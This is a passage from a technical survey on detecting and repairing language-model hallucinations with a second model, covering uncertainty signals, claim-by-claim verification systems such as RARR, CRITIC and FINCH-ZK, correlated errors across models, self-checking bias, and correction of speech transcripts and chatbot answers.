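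Suppose a model is asked ten times when a bridge opened, and it answers 1932 six times, 1931 three times and 1930 once. The entropy of these answers is about 0.90. If all ten answers were 1931, the entropy would be 0, even if the bridge opened in 1932. *From Tokens to Semantics* also uses token probabilities from all the samples, but hallucinations that a model repeats consistently and confidently remain hard to detect.

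Generating ten samples also takes a lot of compute. In *The First Token Knows*, Gabriel and Wang (2026) used a single answer and measured how evenly the model spread its probability over the leading candidates for the first token that carries content. On two sets of short factual questions, this matched or slightly beat agreement among ten samples. They don't expect it to work as well for long texts or confident falsehoods. *BEACON* (2026) combines several signals, including semantic entropy and how stable the answers are when the question is reworded. It reached an AUC of 81, 23 points above semantic entropy alone, but only 54 on a set of yes-or-no questions.

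A second model can help with confident errors because it may not share them. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, had a second model read the first model's answer and computed how improbable it found each token:

$$\text{CMP}=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_2(y_t\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})\Big).$$

Here $x$ is the question, $T$ is the number of tokens in the answer and $p_2$ is the second model's probability. In one example, Llama-3-8B generated 1942 with high confidence as the year the United States entered the Second World War, and Qwen2.5-7B gave that token a low probability. The second model only reads the answer, so the check takes a single pass.

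On multiple-choice exam questions, this signal had an average AUC of 73, compared with 59 for the first model's own uncertainty. But on trivia questions with a supporting passage, Qwen2.5-7B's reading of Llama-3-8B's answers had an AUC of 77.2, compared with 88.5 for Llama-3-8B's own probabilities. Two models will also agree on a falsehood they both learned.

### Checking and revising one claim at a time

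A single score can trigger a repair, but it doesn't tell the second model which words to change. Pan, Saxon and colleagues, in *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models*, separate the critic, which finds the fault, from the refiner, which rewrites the text. In a verify-and-revise system the critic works claim by claim:

1. A model splits the answer into single claims that make sense on their own. In Yan, Chen and colleagues' *Decomposing and Revising What Language Models Generate* (2025), it also replaces pronouns with names, because a web search for a sentence that begins with "It" rarely finds the right page.
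2. The software looks for evidence on each claim. Yan and colleagues retrieve five web pages per claim, cut them into passages of four sentences and keep the most relevant passage.
3. A model compares the claim with the evidence. The checking system in *Stick to What You Know* (2026) has three verdicts: true, false and not known.
4. A model rewrites the claims that the evidence refutes and leaves the others alone.
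5. The system checks the revised text again.

If the answer has a source document, its claims can be checked against that document. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) compares each claim first with overlapping pieces of the document and then with the whole document, and flags the answer if any claim fails.

Here is a made-up answer about a fictional lighthouse: "The lighthouse on Skarn Island opened in 1871. The engineer Ada Holm designed it. Its first lamp burned whale oil. The lighthouse was a hundred years old when its last keeper left in 1971."

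| Claim | Evidence | Verdict | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lighthouse opened in 1871 | The harbour authority's history gives 1881 | False | Change to 1881 |
| Ada Holm designed it | Her obituary lists it among her works | True | Keep |
| Its first lamp burned whale oil | Nothing relevant | Not known | Keep, mark or delete |
| It was a hundred years old when its last keeper left in 1971 | A newspaper reported the keeper's departure in 1971 | True | Keep |

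The fourth verdict is a mistake that is easy to miss. The evidence confirms the year 1971, and the arithmetic works with the opening date in the original answer. But with the corrected date, the lighthouse was only 90 years old in 1971, so the text contradicts itself. Checking only the changed sentence would miss this, so the second check has to cover all four claims together. The system can then change "a hundred" to "90".

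If an answer is supposed to summarise a document that never mentions a lamp, the second model has to remove any claim about the lamp's whale oil. It may keep the claim in a chatbot's answer to a general question, since a failed search doesn't show that the claim is false.

Splitting the text is another possible source of errors, though perhaps a small one. For *VetScore* (2026), which checks answers to veterinary questions, researchers inspected 120 segments by hand and found problems in 11, mostly minor ones such as a slight change of meaning. Correcting the faulty splits hardly changed the system's scores.

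### RARR and CRITIC

*RARR* (Gao, Dai and colleagues, 2022) describes an early system of this kind. It writes questions about the answer, searches the web for each and edits the text only if an agreement check finds a conflict with the evidence. On factual answers by Google's model PaLM, human raters found that the evidence supported 35.4% of sentences before editing and 43.4% afterwards. An editor can also raise this share by deleting claims, so it matters whether the edited answer keeps its original intent. RARR preserved the intent of 90% of the answers. An older editor called EFEC reached 48.3% support but preserved the intent of only 16%, since it often cut the answer down to a single sentence.

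Misleading evidence can cause RARR to change a correct statement. One answer correctly stated that a television series had aired on NBC, but RARR found a page about reruns on MeTV and changed NBC to MeTV. RARR also showed the lighthouse problem when it corrected the number of fingers on Homer Simpson's hand from five to four but kept the conclusion that he could count to five on one hand.

Researchers also disagree about how to search. Yan and colleagues point out that questions can miss parts of an answer, so they search with the claims themselves. Gao and colleagues had found that searching with whole sentences tends to turn up pages that repeat the error. For example, searching with the sentence that California produces the most peaches turned up an article that made the same claim, while a neutral question turned up a newer one that named South Carolina.

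In Yan and colleagues' own comparison, their system scored higher than RARR on GPT-3.5 answers to a standard set of factual questions. Its attribution score, roughly the share of sentences that the evidence supports, rose from 66.5% before editing to 68.1% afterwards, while RARR's rose from 50.8% to 55.6%. Editing added less than two points to their system's score, so most of its advantage came from finding better evidence.

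In *CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023), the model that wrote the answer also criticises and corrects it, using a search engine and up to three rounds of correction. On 500 ambiguous factual questions, the version of ChatGPT tested got 51.8% right at first and 62.0% after correction. Without the search engine, ChatGPT reached only 55.2%, and an older OpenAI model fell from 44.2% to 42.0%.

ChatGPT reached 69.6% when only wrong answers were corrected, which requires an answer key. The ordinary version scored lower because it also made some right answers wrong. Its rescue rate was about 37%, and its regression rate was about 15%.

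### FINCH-ZK

*Zero-knowledge LLM hallucination detection and mitigation through fine-grained cross-model consistency* (Goel, Schwartz and Qi, 2025) describes FINCH-ZK, a system from Amazon Web Services that repairs an answer using other models' answers instead of looking up evidence.

It first rewords the question in several ways, for instance by asking for step-by-step reasoning or a long answer, and sends the versions to different models. The standard setting collects ten sample answers. The software splits the original answer into blocks, usually sentences, and a judge model compares each block $b$ with each sample $s_j$. The comparison scores 0 if the sample supports the block, 1 if it contradicts the block and 0.5 if it doesn't settle the matter. The block's score is a weighted average, where $w_j$ is the reliability weight of a sample:

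$$\text{score}(b)=\frac{\sum_j w_j\,\text{score}(b,s_j)}{\sum_j w_j}.$$

If six samples contradict a block, three neither support nor contradict it, and one supports it, its score with equal weights is 0.75. The system flags blocks with middle or high scores. For each flagged block, an improver model receives the text, a summary of the suspected error and the contradicting evidence from the samples, and rewrites only that block. The improver then receives the whole corrected answer and some of the samples, and writes a coherent final version.

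One worked example is a passage about the computer scientist Leslie Lamport. The detector flagged one of the passage's 11 blocks, which placed his doctorate at Berkeley, and the improver changed this to Brandeis University. The coherence pass then rewrote almost the entire passage and added his work on LaTeX, several awards and other details. The system's summary of changes lists the omission of the Byzantine Generals' Problem as a flaw in the original, but the new version omits it too. A system that starts with precise corrections can therefore still end up rewriting nearly everything, and each added detail could introduce a new error.

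Goel and colleagues tested detection on 847 answers in which people had marked the errors. FINCH-ZK caught 53.1% of the wrong sentences, and 45.8% of the sentences it flagged were wrong. Its F1 score, which combines these two figures, was 49.2. SelfCheckGPT, an older method that compares samples, scored 46.8, and GPT-4 with reference material scored 48.3. Using samples from only one model lowered FINCH-ZK's score slightly, to 48.5. The choice of judge mattered more, and the best judge setting reached 56.1.

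The researchers tested repair on 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. Claude 4 Sonnet's accuracy rose from 71.7% to 75.8%, a net gain of eight questions. Llama 4 Maverick's rose from 68.2% to 76.8%, a net gain of 17, though SelfCheckGPT came within two questions of that result. The table shows how Claude 4 Sonnet's answers changed when the researchers changed parts of the system. For the last column, a language model judged the full response using the benchmark's explanations.

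| Setting | Right choice | Full response judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 71.7% | 50.0% |
| Full system, 10 samples | 75.8% | 59.1% |
| All samples from Claude 4 Sonnet | 71.7% | 57.6% |
| Judge rates the whole response, not each block | 74.2% | 56.6% |
| No correction of single blocks | 72.7% | 50.5% |
| 3 samples | 69.7% | 54.0% |
| 20 samples | 78.8% | 59.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick as improver | 74.8% | 90.4% |

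Removing other models' samples eliminated the gain in correct choices, and removing block-level correction eliminated most of the gain in both columns. Each question is worth half a point, so differences of a point or two may be due to chance.

The 90.4% in the last row is hard to believe, because only 74.8% of the responses in that row chose the right answer. At least 15% of them were therefore judged correct without a recognised right choice. Either the judge accepted wrong answers or the software that read the choices missed some right ones. The same mismatch appears when Maverick repairs its own answers, with 76.8% right choices and 90.9% of full responses judged correct. The share of right choices is the more trustworthy measure here.

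The full system cost about 40 times as much as a plain answer from Claude 4 Sonnet and took 3.4 times as long. Using three samples and judging all blocks in one request reduced the cost to about 12 times that of a plain answer. Goel and colleagues write that this cheaper setup preserves accuracy. Judging all blocks together did preserve it with ten samples, but with three samples and separate judgments, accuracy was two points lower than with no repair.

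In another test, people compared original and repaired answers to 50 everyday questions without knowing which was which, and preferred the repaired version 42 times. The repaired answers were also about 50% longer, averaging 229 tokens instead of 153, so the added detail may explain some of the preference.

### What happens after the first wrong fact

*Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) describes earlier work on "snowballing", in which a model makes further errors in support of a false statement that it could recognise as false in isolation. If that is the whole explanation, inserting the correct fact should let the model continue correctly, and inserting another falsehood should not.

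Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026) tested this in *From Architecture to Output*. They asked three models 200 obscure factual questions and selected 111 responses in which a wrong fact led to further claims. They cut each response off at the first wrong fact, replaced that fact with either the correct answer or a different wrong one, and let the model continue. In the lighthouse example, 1871 would become 1881 in one version and, say, 1890 in the other. Two annotators then counted the errors in the new text without knowing which version they were reading.

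With the correct fact, the share of responses with a later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%. The average number of later errors fell from 1.70 to 0.75, although the continuations were about as long as before. But a different wrong fact worked about as well. Among the 97 responses where the model continued in both versions, 54.6% had no later errors after the correct fact and 60.8% after the wrong one, a difference that could easily be chance ($p=0.38$). When the researchers asked each question on its own, the models answered correctly in only 2 of 111 cases, so they generally could not have supplied the correct fact themselves.

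Sadi and colleagues offer two explanations. Any replacement may break the chain of claims built on the original error, or the later claims may be separate inventions that happen to appear less often after a new beginning. The researchers also chose responses that had already gone wrong in this way, which may exaggerate the drop. Since 72 of the 111 responses came from one small model, ALLaM-2-7B, the result may differ for stronger models or for facts that a model has learned.

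The experiment supports having the second model step in early. If the software replaces a wrong fact as soon as it appears and lets the upstream model continue from there, fewer errors follow. If it waits for the finished text, the second model has to find and rewrite every claim that depends on the error. But nearly half of the responses went wrong again even after a correct replacement, so the new text needs checking as well. A drop in later errors also doesn't show that the replacement was true. The correct fact usually has to come from outside the upstream model.

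Early checks also help when several models work in sequence, because errors can be harder to spot later. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) planted 346 wrong figures in a system where one model extracts numbers from company filings, a second calculates with them, a third writes a report and a fourth reviews it. By the last stage, a wrong cost figure might have led to a wrong growth rate and a paragraph about supply chains. GPT-4o, without access to the filings, spotted 72.0% of the errors after the first stage but only 50.9% after the last.

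They then compared a check after each handoff with a single check at the end. With a check after each handoff, 16.2% of the planted errors survived, compared with 58.4% with only the final check and 60.7% with no check. This comparison overstates the benefit of checking early, because the final check could only report errors, while the earlier ones could pass on corrections. But in the system with early checks, the first check caught 75.4% of the errors, and the later two raised the total only to 76.9%.

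In 87 of the 266 cases where a check caught an error, the wrong figure disappeared but the next model didn't insert the right one, which left a gap in the report. Singh and Pawar suggest putting the correct value directly into the next model's input instead of attaching it as a note.

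## Choosing the second model and what it gets to see

Choosing a second model means deciding how different it should be from the upstream model and whether it should receive the source or only the failed text.

### Fallbacks for translation in 2023

Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues (2023), in *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models*, tested what happens when one translation model takes over from another. They used M2M-100, a family of Meta models that covers 100 languages and comes in three sizes, with 418 million, 1.2 billion and 12 billion parameters. All three were trained on the same 7.5 billion sentences. They also used SMaLL100, a model with 330 million parameters that other researchers had distilled from the largest M2M model, using it as a teacher during training. SMaLL100 was trained on a smaller, more balanced selection of the data, and its decoder, which generates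 the translation, has three layers instead of 12.

The models translated Wikipedia sentences between English and 32 other languages. The researchers identified loops with the four-word rule and detached hallucinations with ALTI, the source-contribution signal. In one such hallucination, a model translated a Chinese sentence about a relative of the dinosaur Velociraptor as "Isaiah also revealed what would become of those idols."

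Whenever one model hallucinated, the researchers gave the same sentence to the others and computed the reversal rate:

$$\text{reversal rate}=\frac{\text{hallucinations that the fallback corrects}}{\text{all hallucinations of the original model}}.$$

When one M2M model served as the fallback for another, it fixed loops more often than detached hallucinations. Guerreiro and colleagues call detached hallucinations "sticky" and trace them to the shared training data. Some offensive outputs in languages with little training text support this explanation. Different models wrote the same sentences for several unrelated sources, and the researchers found exact copies in the web text behind the training data. A fallback that learned from the same bad examples is likely to repeat them. Loops seem to depend more on the particular run, so another model has a better chance of avoiding them.

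A larger model from the same family was a poor remedy too, even though larger models hallucinated less overall. In the languages with the least training text, the average rate was 15.2% for the smallest M2M model and 11.2% for the largest. But a fallback only receives sentences on which the first model has failed, and the larger model often failed on those as well. SMaLL100 hallucinated on only 2.4% of sentences in these languages. As a fallback, it reversed detached hallucinations more often than loops, the opposite of the M2M models, probably because its data, training and design differed from theirs. The largest M2M model, from which SMaLL100 was distilled, had particular trouble reversing SMaLL100's detached hallucinations.

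The researchers then tried two fallbacks from outside the M2M family: NLLB, a translation model with 3.3 billion parameters, and the version of ChatGPT available in March 2023. Both improved the translations of the failed sentences more than the M2M models did, especially for languages with little training text. NLLB was usually better than ChatGPT for languages with little or moderate amounts of training text. Meta built both NLLB and M2M, so a useful fallback can come from the same company as the original model. ChatGPT struggled to beat even the M2M models when neither language was English.

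With ChatGPT as the fallback, loops almost disappeared, but that alone doesn't show that the new translations were right. In a separate test with small errors in the source sentences, ChatGPT sometimes answered in the wrong language or said that a sentence couldn't be translated. Guerreiro and colleagues also couldn't compute ALTI for ChatGPT because they had no access to its internal values. Their results for the outside fallbacks are therefore average quality scores, which don't measure what share of the hallucinations each fallback corrected.

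### Why rare failures coincide

Multiplying two models' error rates gives the rate at which both fail only if the models fail independently. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026) uses this calculation for a system that labels historical documents and accepts an entry when two models agree on it. The models' error rates are 8.7% and 4.4%, so fewer than one accepted entry in 250 should be wrong. Without independence, the two rates guarantee only that both models are wrong on at most 4.4% of entries.

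Models tend to fail together because some inputs are hard for all of them, as *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) points out. Let $p_A(d)$ and $p_B(d)$ be the failure rates of models A and B on inputs of difficulty $d$, and $p_A$ and $p_B$ their overall rates. Even if the models fail independently among inputs of the same difficulty,

$$P(\text{both fail})=p_A\,p_B+\mathrm{Cov}\big(p_A(d),\,p_B(d)\big).$$

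The covariance is positive when inputs that are hard for one model are also hard for the other. Flawed training examples that both models learned from cause them to fail together more often.

The table shows three ways two models could each fail on 500 of 10,000 inputs. In the middle column, 1,000 inputs are hard, and each model independently fails on half of these and on none of the easy ones. In the last column, the models have also learned many of the same errors.

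| | Independent failures | Same hard inputs | Hard inputs and shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both fail | 25 | 250 | 400 |
| Only the first fails | 475 | 250 | 100 |
| Only the second fails | 475 | 250 | 100 |
| Neither fails | 9,025 | 9,250 | 9,400 |
| Highest possible rescue rate | 95% | 50% | 20% |

The last row assumes that a detector flags every failure of the first model and that the second model takes over each time. All three fallbacks have the same 5% error rate, but the first fallback can repair almost five times as many outputs as the last. Anyone choosing a fallback should therefore test the candidates on a sample of the first model's actual failures and check the results against the source.

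### How alike today's models are

Kim, Garg and colleagues compared the multiple-choice answers of more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one public leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another, they did so 42% of the time, compared with about 13% at random. Models agreed on wrong answers more often when they came from the same company or had the same architecture. Agreement also rose with accuracy, even between models from different companies, so two highly accurate models may share more errors than two mediocre ones.

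Choosing a second model from a different company doesn't guarantee that it will make different mistakes. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two were related.

Adding more models doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

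Sometimes every model is wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems, and all of them missed the same 17, or 5.2%. If $\beta$ is the share of inputs on which every available model fails, any system that returns one of their answers has an accuracy of at most

$$1-\beta.$$

The limit here is 94.8%. Chen's most detailed estimate, based on correlations between pairs of models, predicted joint failure on only 2.3% of problems. The strongest models solve nearly all of this benchmark, so a faulty answer key or strict answer matching may explain some of the 17 joint failures. The limit applies to fallbacks and votes, but not to a corrector that writes a new answer.

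The benefit of switching families is also smaller than the translation experiments might suggest. On a mix of four benchmarks, Chen measured an average error correlation of 0.53 within families and 0.46 across them. On a harder test the figures were 0.40 and 0.38. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found no clear family effect when small models made rough numerical estimates. The errors of different models had a correlation $\rho$ of 0.591, so $n=30$ estimates from different models were worth about as much as

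$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}=\frac{30}{1+29\times 0.591}\approx 1.65$$

independent ones.

Different speech recognisers also hallucinate some of the same phrases. For *HALAS* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2026), annotators marked the hallucinations of seven recognisers in 3,611 clips from companies' earnings calls. The researchers had chosen clips on which the recognisers disagreed strongly. Thirteen words and phrases, including "thank you" and "okay", appeared among the hallucinations of all seven. Three versions of OpenAI's Whisper hallucinated especially similar phrases. Nvidia's Parakeet had less in common with most of the others, including Nvidia's two Canary models, which have a different design. This comparison of phrases doesn't show whether the recognisers hallucinate on the same clips, but it suggests trying Parakeet before another Whisper version when Whisper fails.

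Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a way to identify pairs of models that fail together less often. They collected answers to open-ended prompts from 38 models and compressed the texts separately and together. If $C(x)$ is the compressed size of text $x$ and $xy$ is the two texts joined, the distance between them is

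$$\frac{C(xy)-\min\{C(x),C(y)\}}{\max\{C(x),C(y)\}}.$$

A low distance means one text contains patterns that help compress the other. The researchers adjusted the distances for how often each character code occurs, then tested the models on ten separate benchmarks. Agreement on wrong answers, measured above chance with a maximum of 1, averaged 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the least similar. Differences in the answers' meaning had almost no effect on their own (0.141 and 0.139).

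The association was weak, with a rank correlation of −0.22 after Tieman and Markou accounted for accuracy and meaning. The benchmarks had short, fixed answers, so the measure may not work as well for transcripts or translations. The measure could help narrow a list of candidates before testing them on real failures.

### Can a model check its own output?

Using the upstream model a second time, as a checker, avoids the cost of running another model. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested this with 37 models on nine sets of problems. One model solved the problems and another judged the answers. They measured the benefit as

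$$\text{gain}=P(\text{answer is right}\mid\text{checker accepts it})-P(\text{answer is right}).$$

If 60% of all answers are right, but 75% of those the checker accepts are, generating new answers until the checker accepts one should raise accuracy by 15 percentage points.

Models gained least from checking their own answers, somewhat more from a checker in the same family, and most from one in another family. The more similar the two models' solutions were, the more wrong answers the checker accepted. Checking helped more with mathematics and logic puzzles than with factual questions, because checking a fact requires much the same knowledge as producing it. This is a drawback when the second model is meant to catch false statements.

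In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found the same bias in six models that answered questions about medical images. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their own wrong answers. Each model also judged wrong answers from all six without knowing which model had written them. After adjusting for how lenient each checker was and how convincing each model's errors were, the researchers found that the odds of a checker accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high if the answer was its own.

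Even when the models answered the question again without seeing their first attempt, they made the same or a compatible error in 79.0% of cases. Lin and Du found something similar with document pages, most of which collapsed again in reasoning mode.

The second model also has to be good at the task, not just different from the first. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts. The model that wrote the originals (Claude Opus 4.6, according to the logs) found 42.7% of the errors in two reviews, each in a fresh session. One such review plus one by another model found 56.7%. But two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside reviewer, did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the advantage may come from GPT-5.4's ability rather than from combining models. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, was no better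 than a same-model review. Many of the records for the same-model reviews lack the original output, which makes the comparison less certain.

*Hard2Verify* (2025) reports a similar result for difficult mathematics. Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of three models in one comparison, could not identify errors in the stronger models' solutions, though it spotted errors in its own more easily.

The upstream model can still be a useful checker if it gets something it didn't have before. *VeriHarness* (2026) lists several possibilities, including conflicting answers from other runs, a search for evidence on a specific claim, and a list of checks based on earlier failures. A second model from another family would benefit from these too.

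### What a failed output still contains

A corrector that receives only the failed text faces a limit that no choice of model can remove. Let $T$ be the correct text, $H$ the failed output and $Y$ the corrected version. The corrector knows nothing about this particular source except what $H$ contains, so $Y$ can depend on $T$ only through $H$. A standard result of information theory, the data-processing inequality, then gives

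$$I(T;Y)\le I(T;H).$$

$I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. If the failed output reveals nothing about the correct text, neither does the correction. The corrector can still guess, but its chance of being exactly right is at most the probability of the most common text:

$$P(Y=T)\le\max_t P(T=t).$$

Suppose callers name one of five weekdays, each equally often, and a faulty recogniser writes "thank you thank you thank you" every time. A corrector given only this text could replace it with "Tuesday" and be right for one call in five, and a larger language model or a more careful prompt can't improve on that.

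Most failed outputs still contain some useful information. A misheard word often resembles the right one, and the text before a loop may be intact. An invented phrase can also suggest that nobody was speaking. Whisper often writes "thanks for watching" over recordings without speech, so a corrector given this information could reasonably delete the phrase, though it would sometimes delete real speech.

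If the corrector also receives other information $K$ about the source, such as the neighbouring sentences or a list of the people in a meeting, the limit on $I(T;Y)$ rises to $I(T;H,K)$. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2025) describes the same kind of limit for correctors that work from a recogniser's candidate transcripts, which contain too little useful signal under severe noise. It adds a second source of evidence, the speaker's lip movements, which noise in the audio doesn't affect.

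### Correcting West Frisian without the audio

When the failed text does retain clues, a strong language model can recover a surprising amount from it. Hao, Amooie and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can Large Language Models Reliably Correct Errors in Low-Resource ASR?* on West Frisian, which about 400,000 people in the Netherlands speak. They trained a recogniser on 5.5 hours of speech and used it to produce five candidate transcripts per recording. GPT-5.1 received the candidates without the audio. In one setting it had to choose one, and in another it could write its own version.

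On 3,171 public recordings, the recogniser's first choice had a word error rate of 13.5%. Selecting with GPT-5.1 lowered it to 12.1%, the same rate as adding a simple language model based on three-word sequences. Rewriting lowered it to 8.9% with the best prompt, which contained three worked examples. A perfect selector, which always picked the candidate closest to the correct transcript, would have reached 9.6%.

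*Voice Memory for Agentic Speech Recognition* (2026) explains that selecting can never beat this last figure, but rewriting can, because it can use words that no candidate contains. In one Frisian sentence about an information evening, the candidates had "mat", "moat" and "hat", but GPT-5.1 wrote the correct word, "mar" ("only"). This is consistent with the information limit, because the candidates contained enough of the sound and the surrounding sentence for a model that knows Frisian to work out the word.

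GPT-5.1 might instead have memorized the sentences, since much of the text in the public collection comes from Wikipedia, which is usually in language models' training data. Such benchmark contamination would make a corrector look better than it is on new speech. Hao and colleagues therefore recorded a second test set, with 103 sentences from a storybook they could not find in electronic form and 100 sentences that a native speaker wrote for the study. Four speakers produced 811 recordings.

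On these recordings, GPT-5.1 lowered the word error rate from 21.1% to 13.8%, while a perfect selector would have reached only 18.0%. The relative reduction was about 35%, compared with 34% on the public recordings, so memorization can't explain most of the improvement. It may still have had a small effect on the public set, which the test can't rule out because the speakers and recording conditions also differed.

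On the public recordings, the corrector fixed 1,751 errors, or 45.3% of the total, and introduced 422 new ones. It did worst with extra words, and sometimes added words that nobody had said. On the new recordings, it improved 54.9% of the sentences and made 7.5% worse.

The choice of model also mattered. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller open model, raised the error rate on the public recordings to between 13.8% and 14.7%. After training on Frisian examples, its error rate was 13.4%, mainly because it left almost every transcript unchanged.

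These results apply to transcripts in which most words were already right. They don't show that GPT-5.1 could recover a sentence from a loop or from a transcript unrelated to the speech.

### Adding the source

*Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts* (Kudryavtsev, Borodin and colleagues, 2026) compared correction with and without the audio. The main corrector was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which accepts both text and audio. It corrected transcripts from a separate recogniser and its own drafts of the same recordings. The table shows how many fully correct transcripts had at least one error after correction.

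| Recordings | Own draft, text only | Own draft, with audio | Recogniser's transcript, text only | Recogniser's transcript, with audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Russian speech | 31.9% | 2.6% | 18.1% | 2.6% |
| Russian audiobooks | 16.3% | 1.0% | 4.0% | 3.0% |
| English medical dictation | 12.8% | 2.3% | 13.8% | 6.9% |

Gemini changed the correct phrase "loss of hair" to "loss of hearing" when it didn't have the audio, but left the phrase alone when it did. The recogniser had turned the skin medicine oxiconazole into the non-word "oxyconosol". The text-only corrector changed this to "oxycontin", an opioid painkiller, while Gemini with the audio wrote the right name.

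The case closest to a catastrophic failure is a recording of the single word "seizure", which the recogniser transcribed as "see you soon". The two sound similar, so a corrector might conceivably have guessed the right word from the text alone. Gemini kept "see you soon" when it didn't have the audio, but corrected it to "seizure" when it did.

The audio also helped Gemini repair more of the separate recogniser's errors. In medical dictation, the share of words it repaired rose from 2.06% to 3.31%. But when Gemini corrected its own drafts, it repaired fewer errors with the audio than without. Kudryavtsev and colleagues hypothesise that the audio added no new information because Gemini had already used it to write the draft. If so, that would favour pairing a recogniser with a different model.

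The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the audio, because the instructions differed too. Gemini's text-only prompt for the recogniser's transcripts prohibited adding or deleting words, which ruled out changing "see you soon" to "seizure". The figures for damaged transcripts also include mere spelling differences, and those for audiobooks and dictation are based on few recordings.

Other models behaved differently. The open model Voxtral repaired more errors when given the audio, but the damage it did rose in some tests and fell in others. GPT Audio, tested only with the audio, increased the word error rate by more than eight points on two of the three collections. Giving the second model the source therefore doesn't remove the need to check that the model can transcribe it well.

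Giving a model access to an image may also not be enough, as Jin and colleagues found with medical images. When they replaced an image with a similar one, 66.4% of the wrong answers the model had accepted still passed, and so did 70.4% of the right ones. Using the correct image therefore did little to separate wrong answers from right ones. It worked better to ask the model a narrower question. The model identified a visible detail that would distinguish its answer from an alternative, then looked for that detail without seeing either answer. This caught 23.9% of the wrong answers the model had accepted, but also rejected 12.1% of the right ones.

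A second model with access to the source may not need the failed output. On medical dictation, Gemini improved on its first draft by 2.53 points when it transcribed the audio again without seeing the draft, but by only 0.79 points when it saw both. The draft may have led it to repeat its mistakes. Voxtral's error rate rose from 43.9% to 65.0% without the draft because it inserted many extra words, though this difference could be due to chance. For ordinary errors, it makes sense to test the second model both with and without the draft. A loop or a detached hallucination contains little worth keeping, so the second model should usually start from the source alone.

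### Which model to try first

The table assumes that the upstream model has already had a retry and, where possible, a chance to process the source in smaller pieces.

| Type of failure | Access needed | Second model to try first |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent loop | The original audio, page or sentence | A strong model from another family that starts again without seeing the loop |
| Fluent text unrelated to the source | The source | A strong model with different training data that also starts again |
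| Words over silence or noise | The audio | A recogniser of a different design that can return an empty transcript |
| Scattered errors in a transcript | Several candidate transcripts, and the audio if possible | A model that knows the language well and may rewrite the text |
| Unsupported claim in a summary | The source document | A strong model from another family that checks one claim at a time |
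| False answer from memory | Search results or a trusted reference | A strong model that can compare each claim with the evidence |
| Source too noisy or illegible to use | Another record of the same content | None until such a record is available; mark the passage as missing |

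## Deciding whether to correct every output or only flagged ones

A second model can rewrite everything the upstream model produces, or only the outputs that a detector flags. If it rewrites everything, no failure goes uncorrected because a detector missed it. But it also rewrites outputs that were fine, and each rewrite can introduce an error.

### Aligner

*Aligner* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a corrector that rewrites every answer a chatbot gives, with the aim of making the answers more helpful and less harmful without retraining the chatbot. The corrector is a separate model, often much smaller than the chatbot, that reads the question and the chatbot's answer and writes a corrected one. *Generating Sequences by Learning to Self-Correct* (2022) had already paired a generator with a separately trained corrector, which improved the results even when it was much smaller than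 the generator.

The researchers trained Aligner in four steps:

1. They collected 27,000 questions and had eight open models answer them, which gave 57,000 question–answer pairs after filtering.
2. GPT-4, human annotators and Llama2-70B-Chat revised the answers according to written principles and kept any answer that already met them. After more filtering, this left 50,000 sets of question, answer and corrected answer.
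3. In a warm-up, the researchers used part of the data with the original answer as the target, so that the model learned to copy.
4. They then trained the same model to write the corrected answer.

If $x$ is the question, $y_o$ the original answer, $y_c$ the corrected one and $\mu$ the probability that Aligner assigns to a text, the last step minimises

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \mu(y_c\mid y_o,x)\big].$$

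A model that starts by copying the original answer only has to learn where the corrected answer differs. This warm-up improved the final results, but the researchers found it hard to determine how much of the data to use for it.

Correction models with 2, 7 and 13 billion parameters were each applied, without further training, to the outputs of 11 upstream models: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Alpaca-7B, Beaver-7B, three sizes of Vicuna and three of Llama2-Chat. GPT-4 and human raters compared the answers before and after correction. The score is the share of comparisons the corrected answer won minus the share it lost. On two sets of safety-related questions, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 21.9% for helpfulness and 23.8% for harmlessness, averaged over all 11 upstream models. On one of the sets, correction made the answers of three upstream models less helpful, with scores as low as −6.6%.

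In the abstract, Ji and colleagues also say that Aligner effectively reduces hallucination, but in the main text they claim only that it adds none. Their evidence is one test, TruthfulQA, whose 817 questions invite common misconceptions. The 7-billion-parameter version of Aligner raised scores by 4.0% on average. Alpaca-7B gained 11.8% and Llama2-70B-Chat 9.1%, but GPT-3.5 didn't change and GPT-4 lost 1.2%. TruthfulQA has no source texts, so it can't show whether Aligner removes unsupported claims from a summary or invented words from a transcript, and the researchers didn't test repetition loops. Aligner also receives no search results, so it can correct a false statement only with what it learned in training, which may explain why it didn't help GPT-4.

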